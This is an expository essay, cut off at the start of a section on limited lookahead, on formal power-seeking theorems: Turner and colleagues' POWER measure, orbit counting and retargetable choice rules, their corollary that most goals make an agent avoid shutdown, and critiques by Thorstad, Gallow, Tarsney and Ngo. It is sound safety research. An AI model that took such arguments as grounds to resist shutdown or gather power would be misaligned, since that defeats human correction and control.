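# How bounded planning, partial observability and model error change the tendency of agents to keep options open

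## Keeping options open and the result for perfect planners

An agent keeps its options open when it chooses an action that leaves more distinct outcomes reachable than the alternative would. A student who takes a general degree before settling on a profession does this, and so does a firm that leases a site for a year before deciding whether to build there. The behaviour is worth studying because it seems to depend little on the agent's goal, so agents with quite different goals can all have reason to delay committing.

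In artificial intelligence, the idea came before the mathematics. Steve Omohundro conjectured in 2008 that capable machines with almost any objective would have reason to gain power and resources. Nick Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many different agents will probably pursue them. Others, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, suspected that the worry came from attributing human instincts to machines.

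In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalised part of this dispute. They proved that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, a planner that always finds the best course of action will, for most goals, take the action that keeps more options open. An earlier formal treatment had made the large assumption that goals depend on "resources", as Turner notes in the informal companion post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. The 2021 theorems don't need that assumption, but they do assume a planner with no limits, and they use "most" in a technical sense that is easy to misread.

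### The setting, and a fork in the road

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of choice over time. An MDP has finite sets of states and actions, and a transition function $T(s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached $s$, and the agent always sees which state it is in. In Pac-Man, the companion post's example, the state is the whole game screen.

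A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state and plays the part of the goal: change the numbers and you have a different goal. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every state. To compare policies one adds up the reward each of them collects, with later reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\big(R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2R(s_2)+\dots\big),\qquad s_0=s.$$

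This is the value of the policy at $s$. The agent cares about little beyond the next step when $\gamma$ is near 0 and becomes more patient as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest value any policy achieves, and a perfect planner follows a policy that achieves it.

The smallest problem in which keeping options open matters is a fork with two branches. From the start state, the agent can go left to a state L, where it stays for good, or right to a junction J, from which it moves to R1 or R2 and stays there. Each goal is a set of rewards, one for each state, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability of going right is the share of goals for which a given planner takes the right branch. The companion post works through a map of the same shape, with candy on one side and a "wait" state leading to chocolate or a hug on the other. Apart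 from that case, the numbers for the fork come from direct calculation rather than the literature.

A patient planner can ignore the reward at J, which it collects for one step out of a great many. What counts is where it ends up. Going left yields one draw, worth 1/2 on average. Going right yields the better of two draws. The chance that both fall below $x$ is $x^2$, so the better one has density $2x$ and mean

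$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The planner goes right whenever the best of the three final states is on the right. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are on the right, so the probability of going right is 2/3.

The average reward from going right and the probability of going right are both 2/3, but they match only because rewards are uniformly distributed. L's reward falls below a value $v$ with probability $v$, so the chance of beating L equals the average of the reward it is compared with. If every reward is squared, the average drops to 1/2 on the right and 1/3 on the left, while the probability of going right stays at 2/3 because squaring does not change which state is best. A very impatient planner instead compares L with J, the two states one step away, and goes right for half of all goals.

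### Measuring a state without fixing a goal

J seems a better place to be than L for an agent whose goal you don't yet know. Turner and colleagues make this precise with a quantity they write in capitals, POWER. For a distribution $\mathcal D$ over reward functions,

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big(V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big).$$

This is the optimal value from $s$, averaged over goals, with two corrections. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the reward of the state it already occupies. The factor in front puts the result on a per-step scale, since total reward grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. On the fork, the corrected value of L is its own reward, and that of J is the larger of the rewards at R1 and R2. Averaged over goals, this gives L a POWER of 1/2 and J a POWER of 2/3, whatever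 the discount factor. An action "seeks" more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average, so going right seeks more POWER on the fork.

A small result in the paper explains why forks get so much attention. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then their POWER differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$, which approaches zero as the planner becomes more patient. A step that a patient planner can reverse therefore barely changes its POWER. Large changes require irreversible steps, and every choice at the fork is irreversible.

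POWER depends on the choice of $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ is chosen so that only L ever carries reward, L has the maximum POWER and a perfect planner always goes left. The uniform distribution is convenient, but nobody has shown that real goals come from it. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by using orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting which state gets which reward. (The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is defined in the same way.) Suppose a goal gives the final states of the fork the rewards 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to assign these rewards. A patient planner goes left in the two where L gets 0.9 and right in the other four. The split is four to two for any three distinct rewards, and counting it doesn't require a distribution over goals.

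In the paper, "most" is a statement about every orbit at once. For two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$ that depend on the goal, or on the distribution over goals,

$$f_1\ge_{\text{most}}f_2$$

means that in every orbit, at least as many members have $f_1>f_2$ as have $f_1<f_2$. The authors liken it to an election that $f_1$ can tie but never lose. This is weaker than the everyday word. An even split satisfies it, and so does an orbit in which nearly all members are ties. It also gives each member of the orbit one vote. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be far more likely than others to come up in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions and do not shuffle them at random. Their answer is that goals which avoid the bad kinds of power-seeking may still be hard to specify, which is reasonable but isn't something the theorems establish.

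### The swap, and the two theorems it proves

The fork illustrates the idea of the proof. If a patient planner strictly prefers left under some goal, L has more reward than R1 and R2. Swapping the rewards of L and R1 puts the largest reward on the right, so the planner then strictly prefers right. Swapping again restores the original goal, so no two left-favouring goals can turn into the same right-favouring one. At least as many goals therefore favour right as favour left. On the fork, swapping L with R2 instead turns each left-favouring goal into a second right-favouring one, which gives the ratio of two to one.

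The rest of the theorems deals with when such a swap exists. They represent a policy by its visit distribution, a discounted tally of the time the policy spends in each state. The policy's value is the sum over states of the tally times the reward, so permuting the rewards has the same effect as permuting the states in the tally. Write $F_a$ for the set of visit distributions available to an agent that takes action $a$ at state $s$. $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$ if some relabelling $\phi$, which exchanges states in pairs and leaves the rest unchanged, turns every member of $F_{a'}$ into a member of $F_a$. Loosely, the agent could do anything after $a$ that it could do after $a'$, only with different states.

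Proposition 6.9 starts from that condition. Write $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)$ for the probability that $a$ is optimal at $s$ when the goal comes from $\mathcal D$. If $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$, then for every discount factor from 0 to 1

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(s,a',\gamma),$$

provided that the agent at $s$ can reach the states behind either action only by taking that action or one equivalent to it. The expected POWER after $a$ is likewise at least that after $a'$ for most distributions, provided that $a'$ never leads back to $s$. And if $a$ also offers something beyond the copy that is the uniquely best course for at least one goal, the reverse inequalities fail for every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

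The proposition holds at every level of patience, but it requires an exact match, which the fork as drawn lacks. The agent reaches its final state in one step if it goes left but must first pass through J if it goes right, and relabelling states cannot turn a one-step route into a two-step route. Adding a waiting state K between the start and L creates the match (exchanging K with J, and L with R1), so the proposition then covers the fork at every $\gamma$.

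A missing waiting state can change which branch most goals favour. In the original fork with $\gamma=1/2$, the planner compares the reward at L with the average of the reward at J and the better of the rewards at R1 and R2. Suppose the five states have the rewards 1, 0.96, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 in some order. Left is strictly better in 70 of the 120 orders and right is strictly better in the other 50, so most goals in this orbit favour the branch with fewer options. This happens because four of the rewards are high and one is very low, and an average of two rewards is more likely than a single reward to include the low one. The companion post describes the same mechanism for rewards drawn from a distribution with a long lower tail.

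Theorem 6.13 avoids the matching of routes by looking only at where the agent ends up. It applies to planners that maximise average reward per step, the limiting case $\gamma=1$, in which reward collected along the way counts for nothing. In place of visit distributions it uses recurrent state distributions, or RSDs, which record the fraction of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. The fork has three of them: always at L, always at R1, always at R2. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of RSDs reachable from $s$. If $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, then

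$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(D,\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}(D',\text{average}),$$

where each side is the probability that some policy with the best average reward ends up in that set. There is again a side condition: any other long-run pattern that could be uniquely best must share no states with the patterns in $D$ and $D'$. If $D$ has a further member, outside the copy, that is uniquely best for some goal, the reverse inequality fails. The fork passes as it stands, with R1 and R2 in one set and L in the other.

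Swaps of this kind can exist in ordinary environments. If a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, the things it can do forever in one room have counterparts in the other two. Exact swaps are harder to find when transitions involve chance, because a transition that succeeds 90 per cent of the time does not match one that succeeds 91 per cent of the time. Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of RSDs among the cases they leave open. They also leave open whether an environment with a million valid swaps produces a stronger tendency than an environment with one. In the fork example, the second swap does strengthen the result, from "cannot lose" to two to one.

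The paper drew attention for its application to shutdown. Suppose that switching an agent off puts it in a single state it can never leave, and that an agent left on could end up in any of several other states. By a corollary of Theorem 6.13, planners that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any one given resting state. Because an agent can't leave the off state, a planner that avoids ending up there must never enter it. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the game-over screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions over game screens, including ones that look nothing like the usual score, therefore make it best to stay alive. The same reasoning shows that a robot is unlikely to idle in the centre of a room forever, but not that it will avoid passing through.

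Much of this depends on how the modeller defines the states. Being switched off counts as one outcome because the model has one off state. Suppose instead that every state included a log of all the actions the agent had attempted, and that the same number of actions were available in every state. Two agents stuck at L with different logs would then be in different states. The map would become a regular tree in which L has as many futures as J, and with independent rewards on all of them, the probability of going right would fall to one half. Goals that depend on the log are odd, and one can fairly object to counting them. But excluding them turns the claim about "most goals" into a claim about which differences between outcomes are likely to affect how well a goal is met, which the theorems take as given. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* discusses more broadly what such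 results imply about existential risk from AI.

### When the action with more POWER is the wrong one

Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that moving to a state with lower POWER can be optimal for most goals, so the two halves of Proposition 6.9 can't be merged into the claim that perfect planners tend to go wherever POWER is highest. In their example the agent can go north or north-east, rewards are independent and uniform, and $\gamma=1$. The state to the north has POWER 3/4 and the one to the north-east has POWER 2/3, but going north is optimal for only 1/3 of goals and going north-east for the other 2/3.

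Adding an arrow from L to J in the fork makes left the action that keeps more options open, but the probability of going right is still 2/3. The agent at L can now stay there, as before, or move on to J, so it can end up at any of the three final states. For a patient planner, the POWER of L is therefore the average of the best of three uniform draws, 3/4. J still offers two final states, so its POWER is 2/3. When R1 is the best state, the planner can go right and reach it through J, or go left and reach it through L and J one step later. The longer route replaces one step at R1 with one step at L, which is worth less, so the planner goes right. The same holds for R2. The planner goes left only when L is the best state, which is a third of the time.

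POWER and the probability of being optimal can rank actions differently because POWER is an average over goals. An action can therefore score well on POWER by keeping open a choice that is very valuable for some goals and slightly inconvenient for the rest. The probability of being optimal depends on how many goals make an action best, regardless of how much each has at stake. The paper describes this as roughly the difference between a mean and a median. Its theorems avoid the problem by requiring that the options behind one action include a copy of those behind the other. The altered fork does not meet this requirement, because every route from left to R1 is a step longer than the matching route from right, so the options behind left include no copy of those behind right. The results apply to choices between branches that do not rejoin. They do not support a general rule that agents collect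 options for their own sake, and a planner that did so in this fork would take a detour for two goals in three.

### Empowerment, a measure without goals

Empowerment, a concept from information theory, measures open options without reference to goals. The empowerment of a state is the maximum information that the agent's actions can carry about its own observations $n$ steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinct observations the agent can bring about. On the original fork with $n=2$, empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits at the start, 1 bit at J and 0 bits at L, so it ranks J above L, as POWER does.

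POWER and empowerment can differ in larger environments, and Turner and colleagues give cases where they think empowerment gives the wrong answer. Empowerment depends on a horizon $n$ that someone has to choose, and the agent's preferences don't determine it. In one example, the empowerment of a state alternates between two values as $n$ goes from odd to even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows, whereas POWER converges as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one of them lets the agent choose its intermediate stop and its final destination independently. POWER differs between these states because intermediate stops can carry reward. Turner and colleagues concede that a version of empowerment defined over whole trajectories might handle such cases. One advantage of empowerment is that it can be computed without specifying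 rewards.

### What a perfect planner has

On the fork, planning perfectly is easy because it only requires comparing three numbers. The 2021 results idealise the agent in three ways. First, its planning is unlimited, so it finds an exactly optimal policy in an environment of any size, even if that policy uses a route that only one action in a billion would open. Second, it sees the state, so it always knows whether it is at J or L. Third, its model is correct, meaning that it plans with the world's true transition probabilities. If any of these assumptions fails, the swap argument no longer holds as it stands, because it compares the true values of the best policies, and the agent may be acting on something other than those values.

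Turner and colleagues also assume, as they say in a footnote to one version of the paper, that reward functions describe what a trained agent is after. This is only sometimes roughly true. In a note added to the companion post in May 2023, Turner called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Tadepalli had already moved from optimal policies to decision rules whose choices one can redirect by permuting the goal.

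The 2021 paper acknowledges that its planner differs from real ones, because most real tasks are partially observable and even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. It predicts that its main conclusions will carry over anyway, but offers no proof and leaves both problems to future work.

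## Choice rules that fall short of maximising

The swap argument for perfect planners works because when rewards are swapped between outcomes, the planner's choice changes accordingly. An agent's choices can respond this way even if it doesn't pick the best outcome, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* builds a much more general result on that observation.

### Retargetability

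The paper's running example is a Pac-Man level with the same shape as the fork. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he ends the game with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Let $A$ be the set containing only death and $B$ the set containing the two fruits, and write $p(X\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in $X$ when its decision procedure has the setting $\theta$. The setting can be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, or anything else one can permute.

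A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\;p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

Proposition 3.4 then implies that at least as many settings in every orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$. The condition is weak. In one of the paper's examples, $\theta$ is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if it is 1 and lives otherwise. This agent has no preferences, but it meets the condition because swapping 1 with any other number turns the setting where it dies into one where it lives. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets it, trivially, because no setting makes that agent favour death. The condition does exclude an agent that always dies, whatever $\theta$ is.

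The 2021 theorems left open whether more swaps mean a stronger tendency. Theorem 3.6 settles this with $n$-fold retargetability, which requires $n$ permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ for each orbit. Each permutation must turn every $A$-favouring setting into a $B$-favouring one within the set under consideration, and no two permutations may produce the same new setting, even from different starting points. Every orbit then contains at least $n$ times as many $B$-favouring settings as $A$-favouring ones.

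The proof works by counting settings. Suppose $m$ settings in an orbit favour $A$. Applying $\phi_1$ to them gives $m$ settings that favour $B$. These are all different, because a permutation never sends two settings to the same one. Applying $\phi_2$ to the original $m$ settings gives another $m$ that favour $B$, and by the last requirement none of these were in the first batch. Repeating this for all $n$ permutations gives $nm$ different settings that favour $B$.

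The ban on overlaps matters because different swaps can lead to the same arrangements. The appendix describes a contrived procedure that favours death for three of the six arrangements of three numbers, chosen so that exchanging any two numbers gives one of the other three. Swapping death's number with either the cherry's or the apple's therefore always gives an arrangement for which the procedure doesn't favour death. But both swaps lead to the same three arrangements, so the ratio is one to one, not two to one.

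### The rules the theorem covers

Proposition A.11, in the appendix, applies this to several ways of choosing from a finite set of available outcomes $C$. Besides maximising, it covers these:

- A utility minimiser picks an outcome with the lowest utility.
- A Boltzmann chooser picks outcome $x$ with probability $e^{u(x)/T}/\sum_{c\in C}e^{u(c)/T}$, where $u$ is utility and the temperature $T$ sets how noisy the choice is. Near $T=0$ it almost always maximises, and at very high $T$ it chooses almost at random.
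- A best-of-$k$ chooser draws $k$ outcomes at random, each equally likely at every draw, and takes the best of those.
- A satisficer sets a threshold $t$ and picks at random among the outcomes worth at least $t$.
- A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over outcomes, here the uniform one, ranks the outcomes by utility and draws from the top fraction $q$ of the probability.

The proposition also covers an agent that breaks ties between equally good outcomes at random. In each case, if $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and the swaps that produce the copies only reshuffle $C$, then at least $n$ times as many members of every orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$. "Copies" has nearly the same meaning as in the 2021 theorems. Each swap must map $A$ onto a part of $B$ and leave the other copies unchanged, just as swapping death with the cherry leaves the apple in place.

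The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to cherry, apple and death in six arrangements. A maximiser dies in the two arrangements where death is worth 10, and a minimiser dies in the two where death is worth 0. A Boltzmann chooser at $T=1$ survives with probability above 0.99 in the four arrangements where a fruit is worth 10, and with probability 0.007 in the other two. The table counts an arrangement as favouring survival if survival is more likely than death. The results for the maximiser, the minimiser, the satisficer and the first Boltzmann chooser come from the paper, and the remaining rows use the same definitions.

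| Choice rule | Favours survival | Tied | Favours death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimise | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, $T=1$ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann, $T=20$ | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisfice, $t=3$ | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilize, uniform base, $q=1/2$ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The satisficer is the exception. When death is worth 0, only the two fruits pass the threshold of 3, so the agent certainly survives. In the other four arrangements, death and one of the fruits pass, and the agent chooses between them with equal probability. Survival is strictly favoured in two of the six arrangements and tied in four. The entries in the paper's table are correct, but its caption gives two-thirds strictly in favour for every rule, which is wrong for the satisficer. The proposition still holds, because no arrangement strictly favours death and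 two is at least twice zero, but the tendency is much weaker than the maximiser's. It also depends on the threshold. At $t=0$ everything passes and all six arrangements favour survival, while at $t=7$ only the best outcome passes and the satisficer behaves like a maximiser.

In the Boltzmann rows, raising the temperature increases the number of goals that favour survival from four to six, even though it makes the agent's choices depend less on its goal. This happens because the count ignores how much more likely survival is than death. At $T=20$, an agent whose best outcome is death still survives with probability 0.58, because it can reach either of two fruits by chance, and the count records this as a full vote for survival.

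A better summary for rules that involve chance is the average probability of surviving across the six arrangements, which is 2/3 for every row of the table. None of these rules depends on the names of outcomes, so if cherry and death swap utilities, they also swap probabilities. Each outcome therefore gets the same total probability over a whole orbit, and two of the three outcomes are fruits. On the fork, all these rules also go right with probability 2/3, averaged over goals. (The satisficer needs at least one outcome above its threshold, since otherwise it chooses nothing by definition.) With $N$ final states on the right, this probability is $N/(N+1)$.

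### Why a utility minimiser passes

Theorem A.13 extends the result to any rule whose probability of choosing from a set depends only on the expected utilities of the options in that set and of the other available options. Turner points out that this includes some odd agents, such as one that picks the plan with expected utility closest to a randomly generated number. The theorem also covers mixtures of such rules.

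The argument needs two properties. The rule must be blind to labels, so that permuting the outcomes and the utilities together changes nothing. And a larger set must be at least as likely to contain the chosen outcome as any of its subsets. Suppose $A$ is ahead under the utility function $u$, and let $\phi_i$ be a swap that carries $A$ onto the copy $B_i$ inside $B$. Then

$$p(A\mid\phi_i u)=p(B_i\mid u)\le p(B\mid u)<p(A\mid u)=p(B_i\mid\phi_i u)\le p(B\mid\phi_i u).$$

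The two equalities hold because the choice rule does not depend on labels, the two weak inequalities hold because $B_i$ is part of $B$, and the strict inequality in the middle is the assumption that $A$ was ahead. So $B$ is ahead after the swap. The argument never assumes that more utility is better, so it applies to minimisers as well as maximisers. A minimiser of $u$ is a maximiser of $-u$, which a theorem about every utility function already covers.

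Not all these agents value their options, since the random chooser meets the theorem's condition without valuing anything. The theorem describes where agents end up when one counts across settings, and an agent may end up in the larger set because it planned to or because the set's size made that more likely by chance. A maximiser that wants the cherry will avoid the ghost repeatedly, even if someone moves the ghost. A random chooser survives two times in three and does nothing to improve those odds. The count doesn't include this difference, which matters a good deal to someone worried about an agent that resists interference.

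Turner and Tadepalli instead emphasise the usefulness of agents that people can direct to many tasks. An agent that can fetch either fruit on request is retargetable almost by definition. They also study the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and suggest that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, but that is a claim about how training works and doesn't follow from the theorem.

It is also not enough for $B$ to have more members than $A$. When outcomes involve chance, the theorem treats each option as a lottery, a list of probabilities over final outcomes. Turner's counterexample has one lottery on the left, which gives the first outcome for certain, and two on the right, which give the second and third outcomes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.7 and 0.3. The right has twice as many options but contains no copy of the left, because neither of its lotteries has a certain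 outcome. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0, in some order. If the first outcome is worth 10, the left has an expected utility of 10, and the better lottery on the right has 6.3. If the first outcome is worth 9, these values are 9 and 7. The right is better only when the first outcome is worth 0. A maximiser therefore chooses the left, which has fewer options, in four of the six arrangements.

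### Choosing outcomes and choosing steps

The rules above all apply once, to complete outcomes. The random Pac-Man agent, for example, selects one of the three endings with equal probability and then brings it about, rather than choosing each move at random. In practice, an agent usually chooses an action, sees where it is, and chooses again. Applying the same rule at every step can give a different result.

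If the right of the fork leads to $N$ final states and the left leads only to L, an agent that picks a final state at random goes right with probability $N/(N+1)$, which is 0.67 for two states and 0.99 for ninety-nine. An agent that picks each action at random goes right with probability 1/2, however many states lie beyond J, because it doesn't take those states into account when it chooses.

A Boltzmann chooser falls between these cases. Suppose it chooses step by step and values each branch at the best final state reachable through it, and let the three final states have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in random order. At $T=1$ it goes right with probability 0.67, much as before. At $T=20$ the probability falls to 0.54, and it approaches 1/2 as the temperature rises further. A Boltzmann chooser that chooses among final states directly stays at 2/3 at every temperature. A minimiser that takes the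 action with the lower optimal value at each step reverses the tendency to go right. It goes right only when both R1 and R2 are worse than L, which is true of one goal in three.

Under an outcome-level rule, the number of outcomes behind an action automatically affects the choice of that action, because each outcome is a separate candidate. Under a step-level rule, the number matters only through the value the agent gives to the branch, and only as strongly as the agent uses that value. Theorem A.13 can't be cited for a noisy agent that acts step by step unless someone first shows that its whole course of action amounts to a label-blind choice among complete outcomes.

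There is a similar gap for quantilizers whose base distribution isn't uniform. A uniform base makes proofs easier, but quantilizing is attractive because the designer can choose a base that mostly contains conduct known to be acceptable. Suppose the base gives L probability 1/2 and each of R1 and R2 probability 1/4, as random step-by-step choice would, and let $q=1/2$. If L is the best state, it fills the whole top half and the agent goes left. If L is second best, the best state takes up half of the top half and L the rest, so the agent goes right with probability 1/2. If L is worst, R1 and R2 fill the top half and the agent goes right. Averaged over the three cases, the agent goes right with probability 1/2, so the tendency to keep options open disappears.

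With a base of 0.9 on L and 0.05 on each of the others, the same quantilizer goes right with probability 0.1, and every arrangement of distinct utilities favours left. The rule depends on the states' labels, because swapping the utilities of L and R1 doesn't swap their base probabilities, so the first step in the chain of inequalities fails. This protection disappears if the agent optimises harder. Once $q$ is 0.05 or less, the best state fills the top fraction by itself, whichever state it is, and the probability of going right returns to 2/3. Turner warns that people would probably rerun such an agent until it did something interesting, so the base distribution has to be safe when restricted to interesting plans, and its harmless idle plans offer no protection.

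### Objections to counting goals

Most philosophical critics of these results accept the mathematics but question whether a count of permuted goals is relevant to any actual agent. Thorstad distinguishes two readings of the count in his 2024 paper. On the first, it describes a particular agent with particular beliefs about reward. But that agent acts on the goal it has, including any uncertainty about it, so permutations of the goal have no bearing on what it does. On the second, the count describes how easily the agent could have turned out differently. This makes it relevant, but requires an argument that designers and training environments could easily have produced the permuted goals. Thorstad calls the lack of this argument a problem of designer neutrality, since the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent.

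Thorstad (2026) later develops the point as "motivational inertness" in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations of the values that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he commits one.

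A small calculation on the fork partly supports him. Suppose the designers want an agent that goes left, training gives it the intended goal 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise the rewards of the final states come out in random order. A perfect planner then goes right with probability $0.1\times 2/3$, or 6.7 per cent. With a thousand final states on the right, the figure rises only to just under 10 per cent. The probability therefore depends mostly on how often training fails to give the intended goal, which the theorems don't address, and very little on the number of final states. Part of the original worry remains, though, because when training does fail in this random way and there are many final states on the right, the agent almost always goes right.

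Turner and Tadepalli's definitions can partly accommodate this objection. Their set of settings need not contain every permutation, so one can restrict it to goals that a designer might plausibly install, provided that the $n$ swaps never lead out of the set. The theorem does not apply if the designer reliably excludes the swapped goals. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, which would give the second reading a mechanism. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved and needs its own argument.

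Thorstad's other main objection concerns what counts as one outcome. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most goals favour going in. On the fork, turning L into a choice among 98 such endings cuts the probability of going right from 2/3 to 1/50. A defender who accepts this has an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance, which is to add Dreamland. The defender could reply that any sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much alike, but Thorstad holds that this gives up the counting argument, because the original result depended on counting states without considering how agents value them.

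The second reply still seems better. Few goals that people would give an agent distinguish between two ways of counting sheep, just as few depend on a log of attempted actions. But Thorstad is right that this premise has to come from outside the theorems.

### How far a ranking by power can go

J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion in "Instrumental Divergence". On Thorstad's account, if one assumes little about an agent's designers, only a few convergent tendencies remain: to preserve options, to preserve current aims and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow therefore doesn't dispute the tendency to keep options open, but he doubts that it leads agents to seek power over people. Disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A bias towards preserving options is also different from a bias towards maximising the chance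 that they remain.

Gallow also warns that the claim becomes trivial if "power" simply means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without reference to the agent's ends. He considers agents that maximise expected utility in finite decision trees, with goals drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance and gives no weight to complete indifference. In his simplest sense, one position confers more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and more. Agents with random goals are then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. He grants that this is elementary but argues that it has content, since such an agent may accept a sacrifice or a risk to reach that position.

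The result is weaker when outcomes must be relabelled for one branch to contain a copy of the other. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The lower branch contains a copy of the upper one, with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, and an extra option. The third outcome has the same probability everywhere, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1. These preferences are equally likely, so neither branch is favoured. Containing a relabelled copy and an extra option therefore guarantees only that the larger branch is at least as likely to be chosen.

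Tarsney then proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict choices in this way. Suppose there are three outcomes and two actions. One action, the veto, lets the agent rule out any one outcome and toss a fair coin between the other two. The other, the boost, lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless gets 1 from the veto and 4/5 from the boost. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and two worthless gets 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. If nearly all goals are of the first kind, agents choose the veto, and if nearly all are of the second kind, they choose the boost. Both distributions of goals treat the three outcomes alike, so this symmetry can't determine which action gives more power. Maximising is one of the rules in Proposition A.11, so a theory that covers all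 those rules can't provide such a ranking either.

An important exception is a position from which the agent could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. It ranks above almost everything else on any of Tarsney's definitions, and would tempt almost any maximiser unless reaching it required a large sacrifice or the alternative were already very good. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a real chance of such power than about agents in a world like the present one, where even the strongest face rivals and most choices remove some options while adding others. The fork is one of the tractable cases because each of its final states is certain once chosen, but most real choices are probably more like the veto and the boost.

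### Whether theory about perfect planners helps with bounded ones

When Turner's theory still dealt mainly with optimal policies, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him in an online exchange that it was a mistake to think about such policies at all. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for a human would involve being born with vast knowledge, and that you can learn nothing from it about what people do. Turner answered that many training algorithms provably converge to optimal policies, and that the behaviour of perfect agents is a simpler problem to solve first, much as physicists start with an idealised model and then ask which differences from reality matter.

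Ngo rejected both replies. The convergence proofs apply to small problems in which the algorithm keeps a separate entry for every state, and almost no agent of interest works that way. As for the cow, he thought some idealisations describe a different phenomenon rather than a simpler version of the same one. He considered an optimal policy stored as a table to be a cheat sheet, which happens to resemble skill only in very simple cases. He also said that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it.

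Turner's best answer was that results about perfect planners carry over to bounded ones when the advantage is easy to find. Suppose the laws of physics allowed anyone to gain unlimited power by performing some long and convoluted series of actions. Performing it would be optimal for nearly every goal, but it would be absurd to predict that a real agent will do so, since it may never find the series. In the case of shutdown, however, people can already see that most goals do better if the agent stays on, so an agent at least as capable can presumably see it too. Turner also proposed replacing the optimal value in his definitions with the value that a given algorithm achieves, which would make it possible to study the options an agent can use in practice.

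Ngo also objected that the goals an agent learns may be quite unlike the reward functions in the theorems. If networks turned out to be good at learning rules of conduct and bad at learning to plan towards outcomes, training on almost any reward would produce agents without these tendencies. Turner treated this as a separate problem at the time. He later added a note to the thread conceding that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring him had been a serious error. He still thought the theorems were relevant to an agent's internal goals, when applied to the outcomes the agent represents in its own planning.

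Retargetability resolves one of Ngo's complaints, because the agent no longer has to choose the best outcome. The other idealisation remains, since every rule in Proposition A.11 takes the list of available outcomes as given. On the fork, an agent at the start must therefore already know that R1 and R2 lie beyond J, which requires planning two steps ahead.

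## Limited lookahead

A planner at the start of the fork can prefer the right branch because of R1 and R2 only if it plans past J. If it stops at J, it compares one state's reward with another's, and the branch with more options has no advantage.

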